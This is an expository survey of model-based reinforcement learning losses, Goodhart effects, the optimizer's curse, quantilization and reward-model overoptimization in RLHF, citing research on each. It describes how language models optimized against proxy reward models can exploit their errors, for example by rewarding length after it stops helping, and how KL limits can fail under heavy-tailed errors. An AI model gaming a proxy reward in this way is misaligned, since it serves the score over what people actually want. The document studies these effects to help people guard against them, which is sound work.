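*The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) turned this idea into a definition. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if, in every state, they give the same sum of immediate reward and discounted expected value for every policy and value function in those sets. In the machine example, the likelihood model and the truth are equivalent for the values without repairs but not for those with repairs.

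Each value function added to the set rules out more models. In the example, only the true probabilities give the right expected value both with and without repairs, and the owner's model class doesn't contain them. Grimm and colleagues prove the general result that if the sets include every policy and every value function, only the true model is equivalent, so a misspecified class contains no equivalent model. The approach saves effort only if the agent can plan well enough with fewer policies or value functions.

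A model that is equivalent to the true model for several value functions is also equivalent for any weighted sum of them. So if an agent estimates value as a weighted sum of fixed features, such as a robot's height and speed, a model that correctly predicts the expected value of each feature is as good as the true one. Covering every policy is also easy when there are few actions, because a model that is equivalent for each policy that always takes the same action is equivalent for all policies.

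Grimm and colleagues also prove that maximum likelihood can miss a value-equivalent model even when the class contains one, as it did for the machine with repairs. They ran experiments on small tasks, including cartpole, navigating four connected rooms and catching a falling object, and limited how complex the models could be. They collected data with random actions, fitted one model by likelihood and another by value equivalence, and tested the resulting policies in the real environment. The value-equivalent models led to better policies, with the largest advantage in the four-room and catching tasks when the limit was strictest. Decision-focused training showed the same pattern in route planning.

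### Why sampled losses can choose the wrong model

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2020 for Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, is the best-known system that trains a model on values. Its model predicts an internal summary of the next position instead of the position itself, and training compares the value of that summary with the rewards and values that followed. Grimm and colleagues describe this as a form of value equivalence.

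Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, found a flaw in how MuZero's loss and IterVAML work in practice. The value-aware loss requires an expected value under the model, which is usually too expensive to calculate exactly. Agents instead draw one next state from the model, observe one real next state, and square the difference between their values. Averaged over many draws, this gives

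(E_model[V(s′)] − E_true[V(s′)])² + Var_model[V(s′)] + constant.

The constant is the variance of the real values. The middle term depends on the model, so training favours models whose predictions vary little, even if their average is wrong.

Suppose the machine's owner repairs worn machines and now allows any probabilities for the three conditions, so the model class contains the truth. The true model predicts 10 or 0 with equal probability. Its mean prediction of 5 is correct, but its variance is 25, so its loss is 25 plus the constant. A model in which the machine will always be worn predicts 8 every time. This is wrong by 3 but has no variance, so the loss is 9 plus the constant. Even with unlimited data, the owner would choose the second model and refuse an offer of 7 for a machine worth 5.

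Averaging several draws from the model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With four draws, the variance counts a quarter as much, and the model with the lowest loss predicts an expected value of 5.33.

MuZero's loss has a second problem, because MuZero also uses it to learn the value function. The loss compares the value of the predicted next state with the rewards that followed the real next state, and the two states can differ. If the model samples a good machine in a month when the real one breaks, training lowers the value of good machines. In the opposite case, it raises the value of broken ones. Even with a perfect model, if the predicted and real machines always came from the same starting state, the values of good and broken machines would both move towards 5 and no longer show which condition was better.

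### Correcting the loss

Voelcker and colleagues propose estimating the model's variance and subtracting it from the loss, a method they call calibrated value-aware model learning (CVAML). This takes at least two draws from the model for each real next state, which is easy because the agent can run its model any number of times. In the machine example with one draw in the comparison, the true model's loss falls from 25 to 0 plus the constant, while the loss of the model that always predicts a worn machine stays at 9.

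For the value function, they recommend temporal-difference learning, a standard method that moves the estimate for each state towards the reward and discounted value that followed that same state. This avoids mixing up good and broken machines.

They first tested the correction on randomly generated environments with 50 states and 10 possible next states from each, using models too simple to represent them exactly. Across 1,000 environments per setting, CVAML gave more accurate values than both fitting by KL divergence and the uncorrected losses, except when the environment was nearly deterministic. The uncorrected MuZero loss did badly even in deterministic environments, because the models' initial predictions were highly variable.

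The results were more mixed on seven harder tasks, in which a simulated humanoid or dog learns movements such as running. Correcting the MuZero loss clearly helped the humanoid but made less difference for the dog. Correcting the IterVAML loss had a smaller effect, and IterVAML did better than MuZero's loss overall. A deterministic model with the uncorrected IterVAML loss did best for the humanoid. These simulators are deterministic, so the experiments provide little evidence about robots in environments with a lot of randomness, where the correction should matter more.

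A deterministic model predicts a single next state, so it has no variance for the loss to penalize. Voelcker and colleagues prove that even in a random environment, such a model can predict a state whose value equals the correct average, if states and their values vary continuously. The machine with repairs has no condition worth exactly 5, but a machine that wore down gradually would pass through one. The proof covers one step and one value function, and it doesn't show that training will find the right model.

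But avoiding random models isn't always practical. Voelcker and colleagues give the example of an agent that uses a pretrained language model to predict what happens next. Such models usually sample their output at random, so the agent would need the corrected loss.

### Combining prediction and value

The original MuZero trained its model without a separate loss for predicting the next state. Several later systems add one, usually by comparing the model's predicted summary of the next state with the summary computed from the real next state. This gives the model a training signal before the value estimates are accurate, which helps most when rewards are rare.

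Voelcker and colleagues add the two losses together. For models with random predictions, the predictive part is the log-loss on the summary of the next state, so training still uses likelihood. But likelihood now measures something different, because the agent also learns the summary and can leave out details that don't affect values.

In their experiments, the agent needed both losses. Without the value-based loss, it learned almost nothing on the humanoid tasks, and on one of the dog tasks it did slightly better than an agent with no model. Without the predictive loss, it failed completely on the humanoid tasks and struggled with the dog tasks. These comparisons used one design, based on an earlier system called TD-MPC, so they don't show how much weight each loss should get in other designs.

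The two losses can also lead to different deterministic models. The single prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the possible next states. For the machine, the average of no failed parts and two failed parts is one failed part, so the model predicts a worn machine. This gives the correct value of 5 without repairs, because value falls evenly with each failed part, but it gives 8 with repairs. The losses agree only if value is a linear function of the summary, and Voelcker and colleagues warn that such a summary can be hard to learn in complex environments.

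A predictive loss may also make it easier to reuse the model when the goal changes, but only in states the training data covers. Lambert and colleagues took cartpole models from agents that had learned to balance the pole at the centre of the track, and used them to plan for other positions. The agents did well near the centre and worse the further they had to go, because the training runs had rarely strayed far from it. A model trained only on the values for the central position would have had the same gap in its data, and its loss would not have penalized errors in predicted movements that didn't affect those values.

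## Judging how much optimization a measured accuracy can support

An agent that plans with a learned model compares many plans, and a laboratory may screen a million molecules with one fitted predictor. The more candidates an optimizer compares, the more unusual the winner tends to be. A predictor accurate enough for choosing among ten candidates may therefore be useless for choosing among a million.

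V is a candidate's true value, and U is the proxy, the measured or modelled quantity that the optimizer maximizes in place of V. The error is X, so U = V + X.

### Noisy estimates and unusual cases

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy when somebody optimizes the proxy. They describe four kinds, two of which need nothing more than selection:

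- **Regressional:** choosing candidates with a high proxy also means choosing candidates with a high error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.
- **Extremal:** selection leads to unusual cases, where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. For instance, an instrument may read too low in winds stronger than those it was built for.

The other two kinds involve people's actions. In the causal kind, the decision-maker changes the proxy without affecting the goal, as when a teacher alters test scores. In the adversarial kind, other people with different goals exploit the proxy.

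*Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what Goodhart's original law described, and that a definition that includes it has to be very broad. The distinction matters in practice because regressional effects usually make optimization less rewarding than it looks, while extremal effects can make it harmful.

An extremal failure can occur without noise. Suppose each candidate has a feature x that follows a standard normal distribution, its true value is x − x³/30, and the analyst uses x as the proxy. Across all candidates, the correlation between proxy and true value is 0.996. The candidate with the highest x among 1,000 has an x of about 3.2 and a true value of about 2.1, near the peak of the curve. The highest among a million has an x of about 4.9 and a true value of only 1.0. The highest among a billion would have a lower true value than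 an average candidate.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency. A simple formula works in the usual range because the terms it leaves out are small there. With enough precise measurements, the analyst could detect the x³ term without leaving that range. This doesn't work if the relationship changes at some boundary. For example, wind speed depends on height differently near the ground than above the atmospheric boundary layer, and measurements from below the boundary don't reveal the relationship above it.

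### The optimizer's curse

Even unbiased estimates lead to disappointment when somebody acts on the highest one. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that it arises because overestimated options are more likely to be selected. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With 30 options, *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* puts the disappointment at about two standard deviations.

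The disappointment shrinks when one option is clearly better than the others, but more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values are 1 apart, *Correction to: “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) raised the average disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54, with the best option chosen 73% of the time. When the values are 2 apart, the average disappointment is 0.21 and the best option is chosen 92% of the time.

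With many candidates the gap is larger. Suppose the value V and the error X are independent standard normal variables. The highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates scores about 4.6 on average but is worth about 2.3, because value and error contribute equally to the score. The most valuable of the 1,000 is worth about 3.2, so the regret is about 0.95. With a million candidates, the highest-scoring one scores 6.9 and is worth 3.4. Searching more still helps, because the true value of the chosen candidate rises along with the overestimate.

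In this example, the correlation between proxy and value is 0.71 across all candidates but about 0.25 in the top 0.1%. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call such an effect benign. They prove that when value and error are jointly normal and value has the larger variance, the correlation among selected candidates falls to zero as selection gets stricter, while their average value keeps rising. A low correlation among the top candidates therefore does not by itself show that the search has gone too far.

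Their result allows value and error to depend on each other. If a is the variance of the value V, b is the variance of the error X and c is their covariance, each extra point of score adds (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) to the expected value. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, this is 0.67 when value and error are independent, 0.62 when c is 0.3 and 0.78 when c is −0.3. A high score implies a higher expected value when the covariance is negative, because a candidate whose error tends to be low needs a higher value to reach that score.

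Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before choosing. If V has a normal prior with mean m and variance σ_V², and the error is normal with variance σ_X², then

E[V | U = u] = m + (u − m)·σ_V²/(σ_V² + σ_X²).

In the example with 1,000 candidates, the adjustment halves every score. The same candidate wins, but its estimate falls from 4.6 to 2.3, which is right on average. The adjustment can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. An option that scores 2 with an error standard deviation of 0.5 is adjusted to 1.6, while one that scores 3 with an error standard deviation of 2 is adjusted to 0.6.

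Several readers of *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* asked where the prior should come from. A hierarchical model can estimate it from the scores themselves, and Smith and Winkler's analysis used such a model, according to the blog post *The optimizer’s curse* (2026). If 1,000 scores have a variance of 2 and repeated measurements show an error variance of 1, the true values must have a variance of about 1, provided value and error are independent. But we can't tell from the variances how often very large errors occur.

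### Heavy-tailed errors

A candidate with a very high score may have a high value, a high error or some of both. If extreme errors are much more common than extreme values, error is the more likely explanation.

The table compares two error distributions that both have mean 0 and variance 1. One is normal. The other is a rescaled Student t distribution with density (2/π)/(1 + x²)², so the chance of an error above x falls roughly as 1/x³. In both cases V is standard normal and independent of the error, so the correlation between proxy and value is 0.71.

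| Proxy score | Expected value, normal error | Expected value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.24 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.51 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.34 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.00 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.42 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the highest-scoring of 1,000 candidates typically scores about 7 and is worth about 0.6. The highest-scoring of a million typically scores about 67 and is worth 0.06, hardly more than a candidate picked at random. Candidates that score near 3 are worth the most.

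Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit for every positive t, which means that extreme outcomes are more common than under any exponential distribution. They then show that the average value of candidates scoring above a threshold returns to the average of all candidates as the threshold rises, under these conditions:

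- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. When the sum of two independent errors is very large, it is nearly always because one of them is.
- V has a sufficiently lighter tail than X: for some p above 1, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero.

The average value of the selected candidates instead rises without limit if V and X are independent, V has no upper limit, and P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows, as it does for normal errors.

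Exponential errors meet neither set of conditions. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) considers a goal uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and shows that, with exponential errors, optimization first raises the average goal and then has no further effect. With power-law errors instead, the average goal rises and then falls back to where it began.

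### When value and error depend on each other

Light-tailed errors don't guarantee good results if the error depends on the true value, V. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V is standard normal and the error is normal with a variance of 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, but zero otherwise. Errors average zero at every value, yet nearly all very high scores come from candidates with V below 1. With more search, the average value of the selected candidates approaches 1, not zero as Kwa and colleagues say, because candidates with V near 1 need the smallest error to reach a high score. Either way, even unlimited search raises the average value by no more than one standard deviation.

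Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a worse case, where large errors occur mainly for candidates of low value. The average candidate is worth 1 and the lowest possible value is 0. If the chance of an error above x is 1/x², candidates that score above 100 are worth 0.0001 on average. If the chance is 1/x³, they are worth 0.000001. The lighter tail does more harm in this construction because an error of the same size requires a lower value.

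El-Mhamdi and Hoang also construct an example where the average goal value falls without limit, even though the error has mean zero and the same variance at every goal value. The error's tail is heaviest where the goal value is lowest, so the highest scores come from the worst candidates.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system shows how this kind of failure could arise. Users drift towards content they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings for the algorithm, the correlation between proxy and goal was 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the best available setting scored 56,539. They describe this as suggestive rather than compelling evidence about real systems, because the model of users is very simple.

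### Why correlation and KL limits may not help

El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rule of thumb for how strict selection can be. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal across all candidates, selecting a fraction of them smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can do harm. A correlation of 0.9 supports selecting about the top half, and 0.99 supports selecting the top 14%. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

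The rule applies to power-law errors and a goal with an upper limit. With normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that the correlation stays clearly positive down to a fraction of roughly exp(−1/(2(1/ρ² − 1))). At a correlation of 0.99, this is about 2 in 100 billion, compared with 14% under the rule. So the same correlation can support very little optimization or a great deal, depending on the tail of the error distribution.

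Another common safeguard is to limit or penalize D(π‖π₀), the KL divergence of the optimized policy from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the proxy is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy value with an arbitrarily small divergence. If the true value is light-tailed, such a policy barely improves it.

For example, suppose the error is the heavy-tailed one in the table, and a policy behaves as usual except that 0.2% of the time it picks cases with an error above 1,000. This raises the average proxy by about 3, with a divergence of only 0.03 nats. If the policy instead picks cases with an error above a million, but only 0.0002% of the time, the average proxy rises by the same amount with a divergence of 0.00006 nats. If the error were normally distributed, raising its average by 3 would require a divergence of at least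 4.5 nats.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that training with a fixed penalty on the divergence is more likely to raise both the proxy and the divergence, in which case the true value may rise too. They also found that the language-model reward models they tested were consistent with light tails.

A limit on the density ratio would rule out both example policies. The first has a tiny KL divergence, but cases with an error above 1,000 become more than nine million times as likely under it.

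### How a measured accuracy weakens under search

Suppose the average absolute error on fresh cases is ε, and the optimizer draws n cases from the same distribution and chooses the one with the highest score. A case can be chosen only if it is among the n draws, so its chance of being chosen is at most n times its chance of being drawn in a single draw. By the density-ratio inequality, the average absolute error on the chosen case is at most nε.

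If values lie between 0 and 1 and there are 1,000 candidates, even an average error of 0.001 guarantees only that the winner's average error is at most 1, which was already certain from the range of values.

The bound can be close to the truth. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 is defective, with a value of 0 and a score of 1, while every other candidate has an accurate score below 1. The average error is only 0.001, but a defective candidate wins whenever the n draws include one.

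| Candidates compared | Bound on the winner's average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.095 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 10,000 | No information | More than 0.999 |

The more candidates an analyst searches, the more test cases are needed. To keep the chance of a defective winner below 1% with 1,000 candidates, the analyst needs evidence that at most one case in 100,000 is defective. Establishing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 test cases, even if none of them turns out to be defective.

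The bound on the winner's error grows more slowly with the number of candidates, n, if the analyst knows more about the errors. If s is the root-mean-square error, the winner's average error is at most √n·s, because its squared error can't exceed the sum of all n squared errors. If the errors are normal with mean zero and standard deviation s, the bound is √(2 ln n)·s, however the errors depend on the true values.

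| What the analyst knows | Limit for 1,000 candidates | Limit for a million candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Average error ε | 1,000ε | 1,000,000ε |
| Root-mean-square error s | 32s | 1,000s |
| Errors are normal with standard deviation s | 3.7s | 5.3s |

The assumption that errors are normal therefore makes an enormous difference, and it is hard to verify. A test on 1,000 cases provides almost no information about errors that occur once in a million cases, but a search through a million candidates is likely to encounter one.

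These limits all assume that the optimizer draws candidates from the distribution on which the analyst measured the error, so they don't apply to gradient ascent.

### Selecting from a top fraction

Taylor proposed quantilization in 2016 as a way to limit optimization. A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a starting distribution instead of taking the candidate with the highest score. Each candidate in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, so the average error on the choice is at most ε/q. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 has the same guarantee as taking the best of 1,000.

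The next table applies this to the earlier normal and heavy-tailed errors.

| Fraction selected | Bound on average error | Average value, normal error | Average value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10ε | 1.24 | 1.28 |
| Top 1% | 100ε | 1.88 | 1.21 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000ε | 2.38 | 0.53 |

Compared with picking from the top 0.1%, picking from the top 10% yields about half as much value if the errors are normal, but more than twice as much if they are heavy-tailed. An analyst who doesn't know which kind of error is present may reasonably prefer the top 10%.

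The same argument limits harm that the proxy doesn't measure. If a random choice from the starting distribution causes harm h on average, the quantilizer's average harm is at most h/q. This helps only if the starting distribution is already fairly safe. Repeated selection also weakens the guarantee quickly. A plan of ten successive choices, each from the top 10%, can be up to ten billion times as likely as under the starting policy.

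### The dispute over Bayesian uncertainty

A Bayesian with the right prior and error distribution avoids the optimizer's curse, since the adjusted estimates are correct on average even after selection. For this reason, *Embedded Agency* called regressional Goodhart the easiest kind to beat: "just use Bayes!" Stuart Armstrong made a broader claim about AI systems with uncertain goals, arguing that no Goodhart problem remains if designers properly account for all their uncertainty about the true objective.

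Demski (2019), in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, disagrees and withdraws his earlier claim that Bayes beats even regressional Goodhart. He argues that a weighted average of many roughly correct proxies is itself a roughly correct proxy, so if such proxies are unsafe to optimize, the average is too. It may withstand more optimization before it fails, but there is no reason to expect it to withstand an unlimited amount.

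Demski also points out that Bayesian guarantees usually require the truth to be among the hypotheses. Without that assumption, estimates can be repeatedly too high, and updating may not correct them. He thinks a better defence against regressional effects is calibration, which means that estimates of a given size are right on average. But calibration depends on past cases, few of which have extreme scores.

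The heavy-tailed example supports both sides. A Bayesian who knows the error distribution would choose a candidate with a score near 3 and get a value of about 1.5, however many candidates there are. A Bayesian who assumes normal errors would choose the highest of 1,000 scores, typically about 7, and expect a value of 3.5 but get 0.6. Calibrating against past cases wouldn't help much, because only about two in 1,000 score above 5.

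But it may be enough to give heavy tails some prior probability. Suppose the Bayesian gives the heavy-tailed distribution a prior probability of 1%. A score of 7 is over 200 times as likely under that distribution as under the normal one, so seeing that score raises the heavy-tailed distribution's probability to 70% and lowers the candidate's estimated value from 3.5 to 1.5. With a prior probability of 50%, the estimate falls to 0.64, very close to the truth. A prior probability of zero would stay at zero, as Demski's argument implies.

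He also notes that when goals are uncertain, the optimizer can sacrifice the true objective, even if it is among the hypotheses, when that helps enough of the others. In the worst case, the true objective is guaranteed to influence the choice only if its weight is above 1/2.

Armstrong replied that this worst case assumes value is roughly proportional to resources, and that losses will be limited if the true objective falls steeply when something important is missing. To see the difference, suppose the true objective has a weight of 40% and depends on the share s of a budget that goes to one project, while a wrong objective has a weight of 60% and depends on the rest.

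- **Value proportional to money:** the optimizer maximizes 0.4s + 0.6(1 − s), so the true objective gets nothing.
- **Value rising with the logarithm of money:** it maximizes 0.4·ln s + 0.6·ln(1 − s), so the true objective gets 40% of the budget.

Armstrong's reply is therefore correct for objectives of the second kind, but the designers must know that their objective is of that kind. Demski made the related point that plausible hypotheses should largely agree because they all generalize from the same data, though he doubted that this would be enough.

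Armstrong addressed the need to include the truth among the hypotheses by defining the correct objective as the result of a specified procedure for working out a person's preferences, which makes it one of the hypotheses by definition. Demski still expected a method that doesn't assume this to be more robust, partly because people may not have an exact objective. Armstrong's answer also doesn't apply to uncertainty about facts, since a retailer, for example, can't make a model of demand correct by definition.

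Manheim agreed in the same discussion that uncertainty alone doesn't fix regressional or extremal effects, but defended combining several metrics to guard against causal effects. An action that advances the goal will tend to raise most of the metrics, while one that manipulates a single metric will not. Combining metrics fails if they share a flaw.

Demski suggested in closing that better knowledge of the objective justifies more optimization, but never an unlimited amount. The bound ε/q has the same form, since halving the measured error ε lets the analyst select from a fraction q half as large with the same guarantee.

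### What the adjusted fitting methods can correct

Loss-calibrated inference and decision-focused learning help with only part of this problem. They make a model more accurate where errors affect a known loss. This can prevent an extremal failure if the data include the unusual cases and the original fit traded accuracy on them for accuracy on ordinary ones. If an analyst's model includes heavy-tailed errors but a normal approximation to the posterior fails to capture them, loss-calibrated inference might also recover the right choice.

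Neither method can account for a loss that the analyst has left out. Suppose the retailer records a shortage cost of 9 per unit, but the true cost is 99 because disappointed customers never return. With exponential demand and a surplus cost of 1, decision-focused training leads to an order of 2.30, with a true expected cost of 11.3. The normal model fitted by likelihood leads to an order of 2.28, with a true expected cost of 11.5. The best order has an expected cost of 4.61, so correcting the shortage cost matters far more than the choice of training method.

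The methods also can't supply outcomes for actions nobody has tried, such as a price far below any in a seller's records.

Decision-focused training itself optimizes over noisy estimates, so its results on the training data are subject to the optimizer's curse. In the earlier example with 50 past periods and a shortage cost of 99, the order with the lowest average cost over those periods averages only 3.50, but its true expected cost is 5.46. Measuring the cost on held-out periods avoids this error.

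## Checking a learned reward model before optimizing against it

In the stock-ordering and route-planning examples, the decision-maker knew how to measure cost and only had to predict it. Companies that train language models have no formula for how good a response is, so they have to fit a model of the goal as well. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and the company then optimizes the language model for high scores. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The reward model is a proxy for the goal, so its errors change what the language model learns to do.

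### Learning a reward from comparisons

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers response a to response b is

1 / (1 + e^(r(x, b) − r(x, a))).

Training minimizes the average log-loss over the comparisons, which for each pair is

log(1 + e^(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))).

The loss is 0.13 nats if the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one and 2.13 nats if it scores 2 points lower. Minimizing this loss is maximum likelihood estimation, so with enough data a misspecified reward model again ends up as close as it can get, in KL divergence, to the recorded comparisons.

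Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response has the higher score. They then use the model in one of two ways. Best-of-n selection samples n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning, often with proximal policy optimization (PPO), changes the language model itself, usually with a penalty on its KL divergence from the starting model. Both favour responses with unusually high scores, and such responses may be rare in the held-out pairs.

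### How true reward rises and falls

Measuring this problem with human judges would take a very large number of labels. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then optimized language models against the smaller reward models and measured the results with the gold model.

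The gold reward rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fitted the gold reward well:

best-of-n: R = d·(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d·(α − β·log d)

The coefficient α measures the early gain, and β measures how quickly further optimization reduces it. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.2 (values chosen for illustration), the peak is at d = 2.5, which is a divergence of 6.25 nats. Best-of-n has a divergence of about log n − (n − 1)/n, so this corresponds to about 1,400 samples. The gold reward is 1.25 at the peak and falls to 1.16 with 60,000 samples.

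Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The gold reward improved with four times as many comparisons, but not with four passes over the same ones.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence limit that is safe for one method may be wrong for the other. Penalizing the divergence had the same effect on the gold reward as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings. They attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to extremal Goodhart effects. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length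 after it stops helping.

The gold model is only a stand-in for people. The experiment can't detect cases where human labels differ from what people want, and reward models may share errors that people don't make.

### What later work has added

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, found overoptimization without a gold model. They sampled 32 responses to each question in existing tests with checkable answers. On programming problems, many reward models chose worse programs once the number of samples passed a certain point, even though the best of 32 has a divergence of only 2.5 nats. One reward model ranked 73% of pairs correctly in mathematics but only 44% in programming, which is below chance.

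The true reward does not always fall under optimization. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou et al., 2024) applied best-of-n to proxy reward models trained on partly incorrect labels. With one gold model, the true reward hardly fell, but with another it fell for nearly every proxy, including proxies of similar accuracy.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimization a given number of comparisons can support. In their theoretical model, the true rewards of responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of all responses is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, no method can gain more than

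σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K limits how selective the optimized model can be. The other limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The earlier limit on the largest of n normal errors also applies to the rewards of these relevant responses.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M). For their smallest reward model, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the highest gold reward, and one based on log M fit almost as well, at 99.0%. The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. If the gain is proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases it by only about 40%. The tests covered best-of-n and an idealized form of reinforcement learning, but not actual training or human labels.

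The bound explains why gains level off, but not why the true reward can fall. In the example that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the bound is nearly attainable, each score is the exact posterior mean of the true reward. These scores stay correct on average after selection, like the Bayesian estimates discussed earlier, so more optimization can't reduce the true reward. The true reward can therefore fall only if the scores are not correct posterior means, for instance because the reward model is misspecified.

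### Whether accuracy predicts the result

Accuracy depends on how many pairs a reward model ranks incorrectly, not on how much it overrates the worst responses. In the earlier comparison of normal and heavy-tailed errors with equal variance, a reward model with normal errors would rank 75% of random pairs correctly. One with heavy-tailed errors would rank about 79% correctly, even though those errors make a long search almost useless.

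Wen and colleagues measured how closely a reward model's accuracy tracks the results of optimizing against it. They trained ten reward models on data with different shares of flipped labels, then treated each in turn as the gold model and the other nine as proxies. For each pair, they calculated the gain from optimizing against the proxy as a fraction of the gain from optimizing against the gold model. Proxy accuracy correlated with this fraction at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different results.

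For PPO, accuracy was most informative on pairs of one response of high true quality and one of middling quality, while for best-of-n, pairs of middling and poor responses were more informative. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimizes harder and so depends more on how the best responses are ranked. Calibration error was almost useless as a predictor, perhaps because doubling every score changes the calibration but not which response scores highest.

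Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, reported that moderately accurate reward models produced better language models than the most accurate ones. They trained small T5 language models to answer factual questions and scored the answers for relevance, factuality and completeness. They suggest that the most accurate reward models cause overfitting, while moderately accurate ones give more suitable, often more varied rewards. However, the judges that scored the final answers were only 70% to 78% accurate, about the same as the best reward models, so the result may partly reflect the judges' errors.

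Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain this more precisely in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* Reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward between the responses the language model is likely to produce. If these responses all have nearly the same score, the gradient is tiny, even if the reward model ranks them perfectly. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores. Moving the scores ten times closer together reduces the variance by a factor of 100 and raises this minimum time by a factor of about 4.6.

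The theory was tested on a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and another reward model supplied the true reward. Six proxy reward models were compared. Five were trained on different data, and the sixth was made by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but its scores had low variance, and the language model improved much more slowly with it than with less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the proxies even worked better than the true reward.

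After one pass, the true improvement had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the language model's own responses. The negative correlation is weak evidence against accuracy because there were only six reward models, and one was built to have perfect accuracy and low variance. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. With longer training on a proxy, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, so high variance may speed up progress towards the wrong goal.

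None of this affects best-of-n, which uses only the order of the scores. A perfectly accurate reward model is always best there, which helps explain why accuracy predicts best-of-n results better.

### Benchmarks for reward models

RewardBench, the first widely used benchmark for reward models, measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Frick and colleagues trained language models with different reward models and compared them using votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people choose between chatbot answers. Among the top reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce worse language models.

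Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them new. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four. They also used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 responses on seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. Average benchmark score correlated with average performance on these tasks at 0.87. But choosing the best of 16 produces a divergence of only 1.8 nats, so the result is weak evidence about a search through thousands of responses.

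PPO results were harder to predict. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train language models with 17 reward models. Some of the poor reward models scored low on the benchmark, but reward models with scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good results. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and the language model had different starting points, or when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. In these cases, some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the language model. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend copying the training recipe of a good reward model instead of using the finished model. Their advice is consistent with Razin and colleagues' finding that the best reward model varies from one language model to another.

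| Measure | Number of reward models | Correlation with best-of-n results | Correlation with reinforcement-learning results |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench accuracy (Wen and colleagues) | 10 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
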